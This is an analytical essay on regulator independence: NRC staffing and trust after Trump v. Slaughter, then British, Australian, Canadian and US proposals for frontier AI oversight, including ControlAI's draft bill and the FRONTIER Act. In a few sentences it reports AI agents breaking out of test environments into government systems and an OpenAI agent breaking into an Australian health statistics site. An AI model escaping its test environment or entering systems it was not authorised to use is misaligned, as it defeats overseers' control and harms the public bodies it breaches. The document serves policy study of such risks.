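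If a president initially thinks a regulator is equally likely to be careful or careless, four years without an accident should lower the estimated chance of carelessness only from 50% to 46%. An accident would raise it to 82%, but the harm would already have happened.

A regulator who can lose the job over results therefore has more reason to work on speed than on safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the agency similarly neglects whatever its overseer can't see. A president can choose whom to dismiss without specialist expertise, but still lacks the expertise to judge whether the replacement is doing a good job.

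### The loss of experts

In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials learn a specialised job because they expect to keep it and to have some discretion in it. If that is right, an agency whose leaders have insecure jobs should lose experts even when it fires none of them.

The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures reported by Freedom Bunker. About 740 people left and 270 joined. In the 2025 financial year 12.4% of the staff left, up from 7.6% the year before. The agency had been shrinking since 2010, when it had about 4,000 employees, but the recent decline has been more than three times as fast.

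Only four of those who left were dismissed, and nine in ten retired or resigned. Critics who called this a purge were wrong about the method, though Gailmard and Patty's model would predict resignations. The figures don't show why people left. A federal hiring freeze explains part of the fall in staff numbers, and some people would have retired anyway. The departures came before *Slaughter*, so the ruling cannot have caused them, although Hanson's removal may have contributed. Comparing the NRC with technical agencies whose heads the president could always dismiss would help separate these causes.

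Headcount also does not measure experience. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The law firm Morgan Lewis agrees in *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) that senior vacancies reached an unprecedented level in 2025, but adds that the agency has since filled significant leadership posts. By spring 2026 new hires again outnumbered departures. Most of the people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but the GAO considered it too soon to judge whether simpler procedures had made up for the lost staff.

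Dismissals can also slow the work the president wants done. Adam Stein, an analyst who had said the nuclear orders did not undermine safety, warned in E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership* that the commission works more slowly with three members from different parties because any one of them can prevent a quorum. *Trump’s NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* (Martucci, 2025) found the same concern among other supporters of nuclear power.

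### Belief in the findings

Before 2025, people living near a new reactor could assume that the NRC commissioners who declared it safe had little to fear from saying no. If the NRC declares a reactor safe in 2027, people living nearby can't easily tell whether the commissioners believed the finding or were protecting their jobs, so even a correct finding may reassure fewer people.

There is little direct evidence of lost trust so far. Some of the nearly 140 comments on the October rule expressed doubt that the NRC would still evaluate applications independently. The NRC added a subsection stating that the rule did not lower its safety standards. These commenters chose to write in, and many objected to features of the rule unrelated to dismissal, so their views don't measure public opinion.

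Insurance premiums may be a better measure, because insurers have money at stake. American reactor operators must carry private accident insurance. The law professor Jud Mathews predicts in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that premiums will rise substantially after *Slaughter*, especially for companies that cannot show careful risk analysis of their own. Flat premiums would be some evidence that insurers still trust the regulator.

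### A real protection or a formality

Mathews believes the ruling has made a nuclear accident more likely. He describes a regulator that is short of capacity, faces unfamiliar reactor designs and is now less able to resist a president who wants faster approvals. Courts can still require the NRC to meet its statutory duty of "adequate protection", but they usually act after a licence is granted and have little technical expertise. He therefore also looks to Congress, insurers and the companies themselves. He does not estimate how much more likely an accident has become, and because accidents are so rare, his prediction could take decades to test.

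In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) expects the ruling to increase presidential power only slightly. Presidents could already choose which commissioner chaired an agency, and the chair sets its priorities. The Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules under Obama's chair and repealed them under Trump's. The Food and Drug Administration never had protection from dismissal, but by custom politicians mostly left its scientific decisions to specialists. Price cites a 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis that found little correlation between federal agencies' legal protections and their reputations for independence. The European comparisons also found a weak link.

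The NRC's record is evidence against MacCarthy's view that controlling the chair is nearly enough. Trump appointed a Republican chairman, David Wright, in January 2025, but Democrats still held three of the five votes until Hanson's dismissal. By the end of that year, three of the five members were people Trump had nominated or renominated since returning to office. That is a substantial change for an agency that makes rules by majority vote, although nobody can know how Hanson would have voted on the 2026 rules.

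The same record suggests that the protection had mostly gone before June 2026. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's removal of a labour board member stand while her case continued, which signalled that commissioners who sued would probably lose. Researchers who compare the NRC's decisions before and after *Slaughter* may therefore find little difference, even if the loss of protection mattered a great deal. They should start the comparison in early 2025 and measure how often commissioners dissent and how often they depart from their safety staff's recommendations.

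## British and Australian proposals for an AI safety body

Neither Britain nor Australia yet has a regulator for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has fifty years of decisions to examine, but the evidence for the British and Australian proposals consists of draft laws, parliamentary reports and government announcements. Some of these documents show who would make decisions, who could stop those decisions and who could close the body down, though none can show how a minister would behave.

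Britain already has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that AISI has no statutory power. It therefore can't require developers to hand over a model or block a model's release. Much of the British debate is about whether AISI, a new body or a minister should have such powers.

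### A ban enforced by the Home Secretary

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban anyone in Britain from developing or running AI powerful enough to overcome the state. ControlAI, a campaign group that considers such systems an extinction risk, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Bills from MPs who are not ministers, such as Sobel, very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes.

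ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026, sets out the powers in detail. Its definition of superintelligence is almost identical to the one Out-Law quotes from the September bill. This suggests ControlAI changed little over the summer, though some clauses may differ.

The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Acting only after a system has demonstrated this ability would be too late, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors. These include computing power and skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft also bans AI research that AI systems carry out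 largely without human direction.

Most of the powers belong to the "Secretary of State", which the draft defines as the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security. This fits the campaign's view of superintelligence, which Sobel argued in July the government must treat as a national security priority. Ministers' access to intelligence justifies their extra control over nuclear security, but that reasoning applies only partly to AI, because a Home Secretary may well know who wants to attack a power station without knowing whether a new training method will make a model better at hacking.

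### Precautions that need a published argument

Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to make regulations listing the precautions developers must take to avoid materially improving the four skills. The precautions must include filtering training data and making sure training does not reward the dangerous behaviour. A developer that ignored them without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence.

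Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary has to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". Suppose the regulations told developers to remove hacking tutorials from their training data. The assessment would have to explain:

1. how a model trained on the tutorials could become a better hacker;
2. how removing them would reduce that risk;
3. why the precautions as a whole give reasonable assurance;
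4. why they don't restrict developers more than the risk requires.

The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months, and whenever the regulations are made or materially changed.

Clause 13 is unusual because it requires the minister to set out the technical case for a rule before the rule exists. The older statutes mostly require a regulator to explain itself to a minister, or a minister to explain an intervention. The duty won't improve a Home Secretary's understanding of machine learning, but an academic who reads the assessment can point out, for example, that filtering tutorials is useless if a model can learn the same things from ordinary code. A court could also check that the assessment contains all four parts.

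The draft requires the Home Secretary to consider the best available scientific evidence, and it defines a "material" improvement as one that a person with relevant expertise would consider meaningful. Both provisions depend on experts, but the draft does not provide any or mention AISI. In practice, specialists somewhere in government would write the assessment and the Home Secretary would sign it.

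Parliament's check on regulations under clause 13 is weaker than its check on Ofcom's codes after a direction. The regulations follow the "negative procedure", which means they become law without a vote unless either House rejects them. Adding a fifth precursor skill, by contrast, would need both Houses to vote in favour.

### Two ways to stop a developer

Clause 26 creates suspension notices and clause 29 creates emergency directions. Both let the Home Secretary stop a company's work, and ignoring either would be a crime.

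| | Suspension notice | Emergency direction |
|---|---|---|
| When the Home Secretary can use it | On a reasonable belief that the company has broken the rules, is breaking them or is likely to, and that carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | On a reasonable belief that a precursor skill in the company's system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to British security, even if the company has obeyed every rule |
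| What it can require | Stopping an activity, or the use of particular systems, equipment or computing power | The same, restrictions or changes short of stopping, and any other necessary and proportionate step |
| How long it lasts | As long as the notice specifies | Up to six months, renewable any number of times |
| Reasons to the company | The grounds | The grounds, including the evidence or assessment behind them |
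| Reasons to Parliament | None | A statement with each renewal |

The draft limits the emergency direction more tightly than the suspension notice, even though the direction sounds more drastic. The Home Secretary has to consider whether a milder measure would do, and must review the direction before renewing it. A suspension notice has no maximum length, and Parliament need not be told about it. A Home Secretary who could argue that a company was *likely* to break a rule would have good reason to choose the notice. The draft has no special appeal against either, so a company would have to ask a court whether the Home Secretary's belief was reasonable.

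A larger problem is that the Home Secretary has to give reasons only for intervening. The Home Secretary can withdraw a suspension notice without explanation, and an emergency direction expires if the Home Secretary does nothing. ControlAI worries mainly that governments will do too little, yet its draft would let a Home Secretary give in to a company's lobbying without having to explain why. The draft makes relaxing controls harder in only one case, by requiring a vote of both Houses to remove a computing supplier from the register of regulated providers. A simple fix would be to require the Home Secretary to publish the experts' recommendation whenever a notice or direction ended against their advice.

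### An authority that shares its powers with the minister

Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary designate a public authority to carry out enforcement. The authority could inspect companies, issue notices and give emergency directions on the Home Secretary's behalf. It could not write the precautions under clause 13, because clause 31 covers only enforcement powers. The Home Secretary would keep all the powers given to the authority and remain responsible for how it used them.

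Suppose the Home Secretary designates AISI. Its testers find that a new model can break into bank networks unaided, and they issue a notice suspending further training. The Home Secretary can withdraw the notice the same day. If the testers instead consider the model safe, the Home Secretary can issue a direction anyway. The Home Secretary can also end the designation with new regulations, again under the negative procedure.

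The authority would have almost no legal independence, but it could have a great deal in practice, because the Home Secretary would have only a guess to set against the testers' judgement. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, which the statute would give the Home Secretary, from real authority, which the testers could hold. A cautious minister may accept whatever the testers recommend, because he or she would be legally responsible for withdrawing the notice on a model that later caused a disaster.

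The draft also removes some of the outside help a minister would need to question the testers. Under clause 25, inspectors can test a model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the detailed results. The Home Secretary may publish only general conclusions. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to pass it. But university researchers can't find mistakes in a test that nobody outside government has seen. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with clause 29, which entitles a company to know the evidence behind a direction. Letting a few cleared outside scientists examine the tests would preserve most of the secrecy and give the Home Secretary a second opinion.

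### The government's response

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government called a ban the wrong approach but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, is set for 13 November, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the bill is unlikely to get much further without government backing.

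On the day of the letter, the government also rejected a proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government's argument that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing it elsewhere.

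That objection applies to clause 29 too. Under ControlAI's draft, a company commits an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, so an emergency direction could stop a training run in a data centre in Manchester but not one in Texas. This limit is a good reason not to expect much from the power alone, and ControlAI seems to agree, since its draft also obliges the government to seek an international ban. But it doesn't justify going without the power, which could still keep a dangerous system off British computers.

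The British government has not ruled out legislation. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at his party's conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

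John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who copies books without a licence risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, a developer could avoid the ban by buying licences, and the resulting model would be no safer.

Burnham has since taken a more urgent tone. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports his warning that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent testing.

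This leaves ministers to decide on AISI's advice while the companies cooperate voluntarily. Burnham also asked AISI to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the risks. Publication could matter more than the committee because, like the published minutes of Kenneth Clarke's meetings with the Bank of England, it makes it harder for ministers to reject expert advice unnoticed. But Burnham chose to have this letter published and is not obliged to do the same with later ones.

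### An authority the minister could dissolve

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a gentler body in November 2023. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill reached its third reading in the House of Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, and lapsed with that summer's general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading. In June 2026 he was still asking the government for its view of the case for a bill covering AI in every sector, according to Hansard (2026).

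The bill would create an AI Authority to monitor the existing regulators rather than replace them. Lord Holmes's own *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) says the Authority would check whether the regulatory system as a whole works and whether principles such as safety, transparency and accountability are followed in practice. For example, the medicines regulator would still decide whether a hospital could use an AI tool to read scans. The Authority might report that the medicines regulator and the financial regulator were treating the same kind of error very differently, or that neither was responsible for it.

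Clause 1 would let the Secretary of State change the Authority's functions by regulations, or dissolve it, after consulting whoever the minister considered appropriate. The minister would not need any knowledge of AI to use either power.

The power to change the Authority's functions is defensible, because a list of AI problems written in 2023 would not have been right for 2026, and new Acts take years. The power to dissolve the Authority is much harder to defend. Its main task would be to find gaps in the government's own arrangements, so its most useful reports would often embarrass the minister who could close it.

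Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni found that European politicians have rarely abolished independent bodies. A minister might never use the power to dissolve the Authority, but its staff would still know the power existed. Removing that power would not fully protect them, because a minister could still take away all the Authority's important functions. A better clause would let the minister add functions by regulations but require an Act to remove them.

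### An independent regulator for every sector

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. Six days after he introduced his bill, the committee made a very different proposal, for one independent statutory body to oversee AI in every sector. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the body's proposed powers, which include testing systems, stopping a launch, ordering a product off the market, writing mandatory codes and punishing companies that break them. High-risk uses would also need advance approval, but this would be the regulator approving a company's product, as with a medicine, rather than a minister approving the regulator's decisions.

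The regulator would therefore make decisions that Sobel's bill leaves to the Home Secretary. This may be because the two proposals deal with different dangers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes harms including the profiling of prisoners and the use of facial recognition in public places. Public authorities are responsible for some of these harms, so a minister with the final say could end up judging the government's own conduct. Elizabeth Denham raised the same objection to ministerial approval of the Information Commissioner's codes.

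Setting up the body by statute, as Lord Holmes proposed for his Authority, would not by itself protect it from ministerial control. Its independence would depend heavily on who appointed the board and whether the Act let a minister issue directions. Ennser-Jedenastik's European data suggest that ministers would take more interest in those appointments if the body had stronger legal protection.

A single body for every sector might also lack the specialist knowledge to understand how different industries use AI, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*. It might know less about reading scans than the medicines regulator, and less about data protection than the Information Commissioner's Office. The Office told the committee that it did not consider AI's privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". An Act would have to settle which regulator prevailed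 when the new body and an existing one disagreed. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November.

The committee also wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. Britain would then have two bodies testing AI. They would compete for the same scarce specialists, which is a serious drawback, but a minister could learn from their disagreements. If the regulator had approved a model that AISI considered dangerous, the minister would know, without having to understand either test, that the decision deserved an inquiry.

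### Who should test and who should decide

Before it published its draft, ControlAI planned to make AISI the regulator. The people who understood the tests would then make the decisions, so no information would be lost in passing their findings to an official. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former prime minister, has argued for an independent AISI that does not regulate.

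One argument for separating testing from licensing and enforcement is that developers that now share models voluntarily might reveal less to a body that could punish them. Aghion and Tirole's model describes a similar problem, in which a subordinate hides information from a boss who can overrule them. Compulsory access would only partly solve this, since a company could hand over a model without disclosing the weaknesses it knows about. A body that both tests and licenses would also have a motive to play down later evidence that it had licensed something dangerous. The disadvantage of separation is that an AISI without powers can only warn, and depends on someone else being willing to act.

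The Commons committee that covers business and science supplied that someone in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises its plan:

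- ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept;
- AISI gives them technical evidence;
- a new regulator, separate from AISI, enforces the resulting requirements.

The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims. It could also pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use.

Of the British proposals, this one comes closest to giving each decision to the people who know enough to make it. A minister is as qualified as an engineer to decide how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research, because that is a question of values. But a limit on risk means little until somebody decides how to measure the risk.

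Suppose ministers decide that a model must give useful help with a serious cyberattack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, and AISI's testers try 300 times without getting any. A model that helps in 1 in 100 attempts on average would still have a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 independent trials in which the model never helps. Even then, the result would cover only the methods they had tried, and a criminal might think of a better one.

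AISI's choice of methods, number of trials and confidence level would therefore affect which models passed at least as much as the ministers' figure of 1 in 1,000. Ministers would still have a real choice under the committee's plan, and they could also specify the confidence level, but they would have to ask AISI what was feasible. The new regulator would depend on AISI in the same way unless it hired its own testers.

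### What Australia has announced

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator.

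According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the main duties of frontier AI companies would be to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian government is already writing the legislation, and Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that it will include the regulator.

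The government has not published a draft law or a start date, or settled the size of the penalties. It describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability, which is too vague to apply to a particular product. Until a draft appears, nobody outside government can tell who would appoint the regulator's head, whether a minister could direct the regulator or who could abolish it. The announced powers would let the regulator penalise companies that break the rules. It is unclear whether it could also stop a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule, as clause 29 of ControlAI's draft would allow.

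The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, though some are less definite than they sound. One asks agencies to "consider options" for criminal law, such as an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, so accepting it only commits the government to considering the offence. The government has not released the full review, which Albanese attributed to national security, so outsiders can't compare the plan with the evidence for it.

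Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute will assess the models and that it sits inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, it expected the institute to work alongside existing regulators (Lundie, 2025, *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*).

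This could reverse the usual expertise gap. The minister's own staff could be the best-informed people, and the regulator might have to ask them whether a company had broken the rules. It would also give the minister a quiet way to influence a regulator described in law as independent, because the department could decide which models the institute tested first and how many testers to fund.

The regulator could protect itself by hiring some testers, or by having a legal right to commission tests from the institute and publish the results. Both options require someone to find the staff. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

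Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government proposed in 2022, would have tied the regulator even more closely to the minister. The innovation minister could have chosen a senior official in the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated enforcement to that official, much as clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate it to an authority. But the same department was also responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry, the sort of conflict that had led the United States to split up its Atomic Energy Commission. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

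### The proposals compared

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks a power that a minister could use well only by relying on experts at the body concerned or at a testing institute. The last column has no daggers because a minister needs no technical knowledge to close a body down.

| Proposal | Setting the rules | Stopping a model | Overruling the body | Ending the body or its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
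| ControlAI's May draft | Home Secretary, after publishing an assessment † | Home Secretary, or an authority acting for the Home Secretary † | Home Secretary can withdraw its notices or issue others † | Home Secretary, by regulations |
| ControlAI's earlier plan | Depends on the Act | AISI, as regulator | Depends on the Act | Depends on the Act |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Existing regulators, with the Authority monitoring them | Existing regulators, where they already have the power | Minister can change the Authority's functions | Minister, by regulations after consultation |
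| Joint Committee on Human Rights | The new body, through mandatory codes | The new body | Depends on how the Act protects its independence | Depends on the Act |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Ministers set the acceptable risk † | The new regulator | Depends on the Act | Depends on the Act |
| Tony Blair Institute | Not AISI | Not AISI | AISI would make no regulatory decisions | Depends on the Act |
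| Australia's announcement | Parliament and the national AI standards; who would update them is undecided † | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Canada's lapsed bill | Cabinet, by regulations † | Minister, or the commissioner by delegation † | Minister † | Minister, by ending the designation |

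## US proposals for federal AI oversight

The US Congress is considering a much more detailed plan than any Australia has published. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. They wanted one national standard on catastrophic risk instead of differing state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

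The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide AI oversight between two officials in the Department of Commerce. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license private bodies (independent verification organizations, or IVOs) to assess developers' safety practices. The Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could order a developer to stop work on a model or withdraw it.

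The bill addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Developers' duties increase with their size.

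| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does |
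| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Also hire an IVO to assess whether its safety measures are good enough |

### An office created in one sentence

Critics object that the bill barely sets up the office that would carry it out. A single sentence in the bill's definitions covers the post of Under Secretary and has the Secretary appoint the official. The department's other Under Secretaries, by contrast, are nominated by the president and voted on by the Senate. The bill sets no term, qualifications or grounds for dismissal. When an American statute does not cover dismissal, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them, so the Secretary could replace the Under Secretary at any time.

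Congress might be able to give the Under Secretary some protection from removal. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials below an agency's head, and the 1886 precedent covers officials appointed by department heads, as this one would be. But a court might decide that an official who writes binding rules for a whole industry is too senior to qualify.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set up a confidential system for incident reports and write regulations on safety frameworks, on IVO licences, and on which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also have to review every incident report from a developer. The bill authorises no money for this work and gives no special power to hire experts. The Under Secretary could charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

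The sponsors' June draft would have given much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing testing and standards centre, but the July bill doesn't mention CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

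The change may reflect procedure more than policy. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the 269-page draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Another part of the package could still fund the office.

The bill's main safeguard might never start if nobody funds it. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin, but the bill's limits on state AI laws would apply from the start. A Secretary who disliked the scheme could stall it by understaffing the office. A court could order the Under Secretary to issue overdue regulations, but would find it harder to make the Under Secretary approve an applicant.

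### What an IVO would judge

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

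The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the response was adequate.

The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and gives it a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. Testers would struggle to tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened. The standard also treats a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $10 billion, which many people would reject.

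That question is about values as much as engineering. The Commons business committee would leave it to ministers. The FRONTIER Act would have a private body, the IVO, decide it first, although the Under Secretary's regulations could narrow the IVO's choices.

Under the bill, a developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing the IVO access or failing to respond to its report, but not for leaving in place a risk that the IVO considers unacceptable. If the risk is not imminent, the bill would give the federal government no new power to stop the model.

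### An emergency order from evidence to court

If an IVO concluded that a model already on sale could shut down a regional power grid without human help, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The developer could also provide the first evidence, since it would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, within 72 hours. If an incident put lives at imminent risk, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Secretary could also act without waiting for a report or referral.

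In this example, the Secretary acts quickly and the developer uses every chance to object.

| Date | Step | Technical judgement, and whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk | What the model can do, and how soon: the IVO, using methods the Under Secretary approved |
| 4 March | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | None |
| 6 March | The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | Whether the early evidence is good enough, and whether there is time to let the developer fix the problem first: the Secretary |
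| 9 March | The Secretary sends the order and its basis to four congressional committees | None required |
| 16 March | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day allowed | Which evidence to dispute: the developer's experts |
| 15 April | The Secretary rules on the developer's objections, on the last day allowed | Whether adequate evidence supports the order: the Secretary, perhaps after a hearing officer of the Secretary's choice has heard the case |
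| 19 April | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would expire | Whether the risk is still imminent: the Secretary |
| 20 April | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | Whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary or unlawful: a judge |
| 18 July | The final order expires unless the Secretary has renewed it | Whether current facts still justify the order: the Secretary |

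The Secretary makes most of these judgements but is likely to know the least about the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but states that the two need not agree. Before the final order, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish such methods, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to publish them.

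The developer would have some protection, because the Secretary would have to show it all the information behind the order and would bear the burden of proof at the hearing. But the Secretary would also decide whether that burden had been met. A judge would later review the case and would probably examine the Secretary's reasoning without repeating the IVO's tests.

The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it. Before a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore keep a product off the market for 45 days and then let the provisional order lapse, without defending the evidence in court. The Secretary could not then repeat the order on the same facts.

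The Secretary could more easily hide a mistaken decision to ignore the IVO's referral, because the bill would not require a reply, an explanation or a notice to Congress. State attorneys general who had asked to receive IVO referrals would at least know about the referral. The Secretary would, however, have to publish the reasons for ending an order early and notify Congress. ControlAI's British draft has no such requirement.

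### Limits that age

Some of these controls would work even if nobody in government understood the model. A judge can see without technical knowledge that a provisional order has lasted 45 days, or that the Secretary has issued the same order twice. Congress can set such limits in advance, and they should still make sense in ten years.

Another limit would make the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would prevent a Secretary from using a different law to avoid the hearing and time limits, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. An official could still cite another danger, but a court could ask whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

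The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably become outdated much faster. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The bill would not cover the later two models, though they would be just as dangerous.

The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to account for efficiency gains and to include every model that presents catastrophic risk, which would often mean lowering it. The financial thresholds have the same problem. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion over three years would not need an IVO, however dangerous its models were.

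A reasonable argument for the restriction is that officials shouldn't be able to extend a law to small companies without asking Congress. But Congress could let the Under Secretary move the thresholds in either direction and still use the Congressional Review Act to cancel a change it disliked.

States could not easily fill the gap either, because the bill as introduced would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The bar would apply even to developers whose models are too small for the federal rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California, New York and Illinois laws among the targets.

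The June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, whereas the July bill's ban has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, considers three years far too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### A commission for AI

In June 2026, the month of the *Slaughter* ruling, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency modeled on the federal commissions for nuclear power and energy. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that the ruling has taken this option "off the table", if independence means the president cannot remove the commissioners at will.

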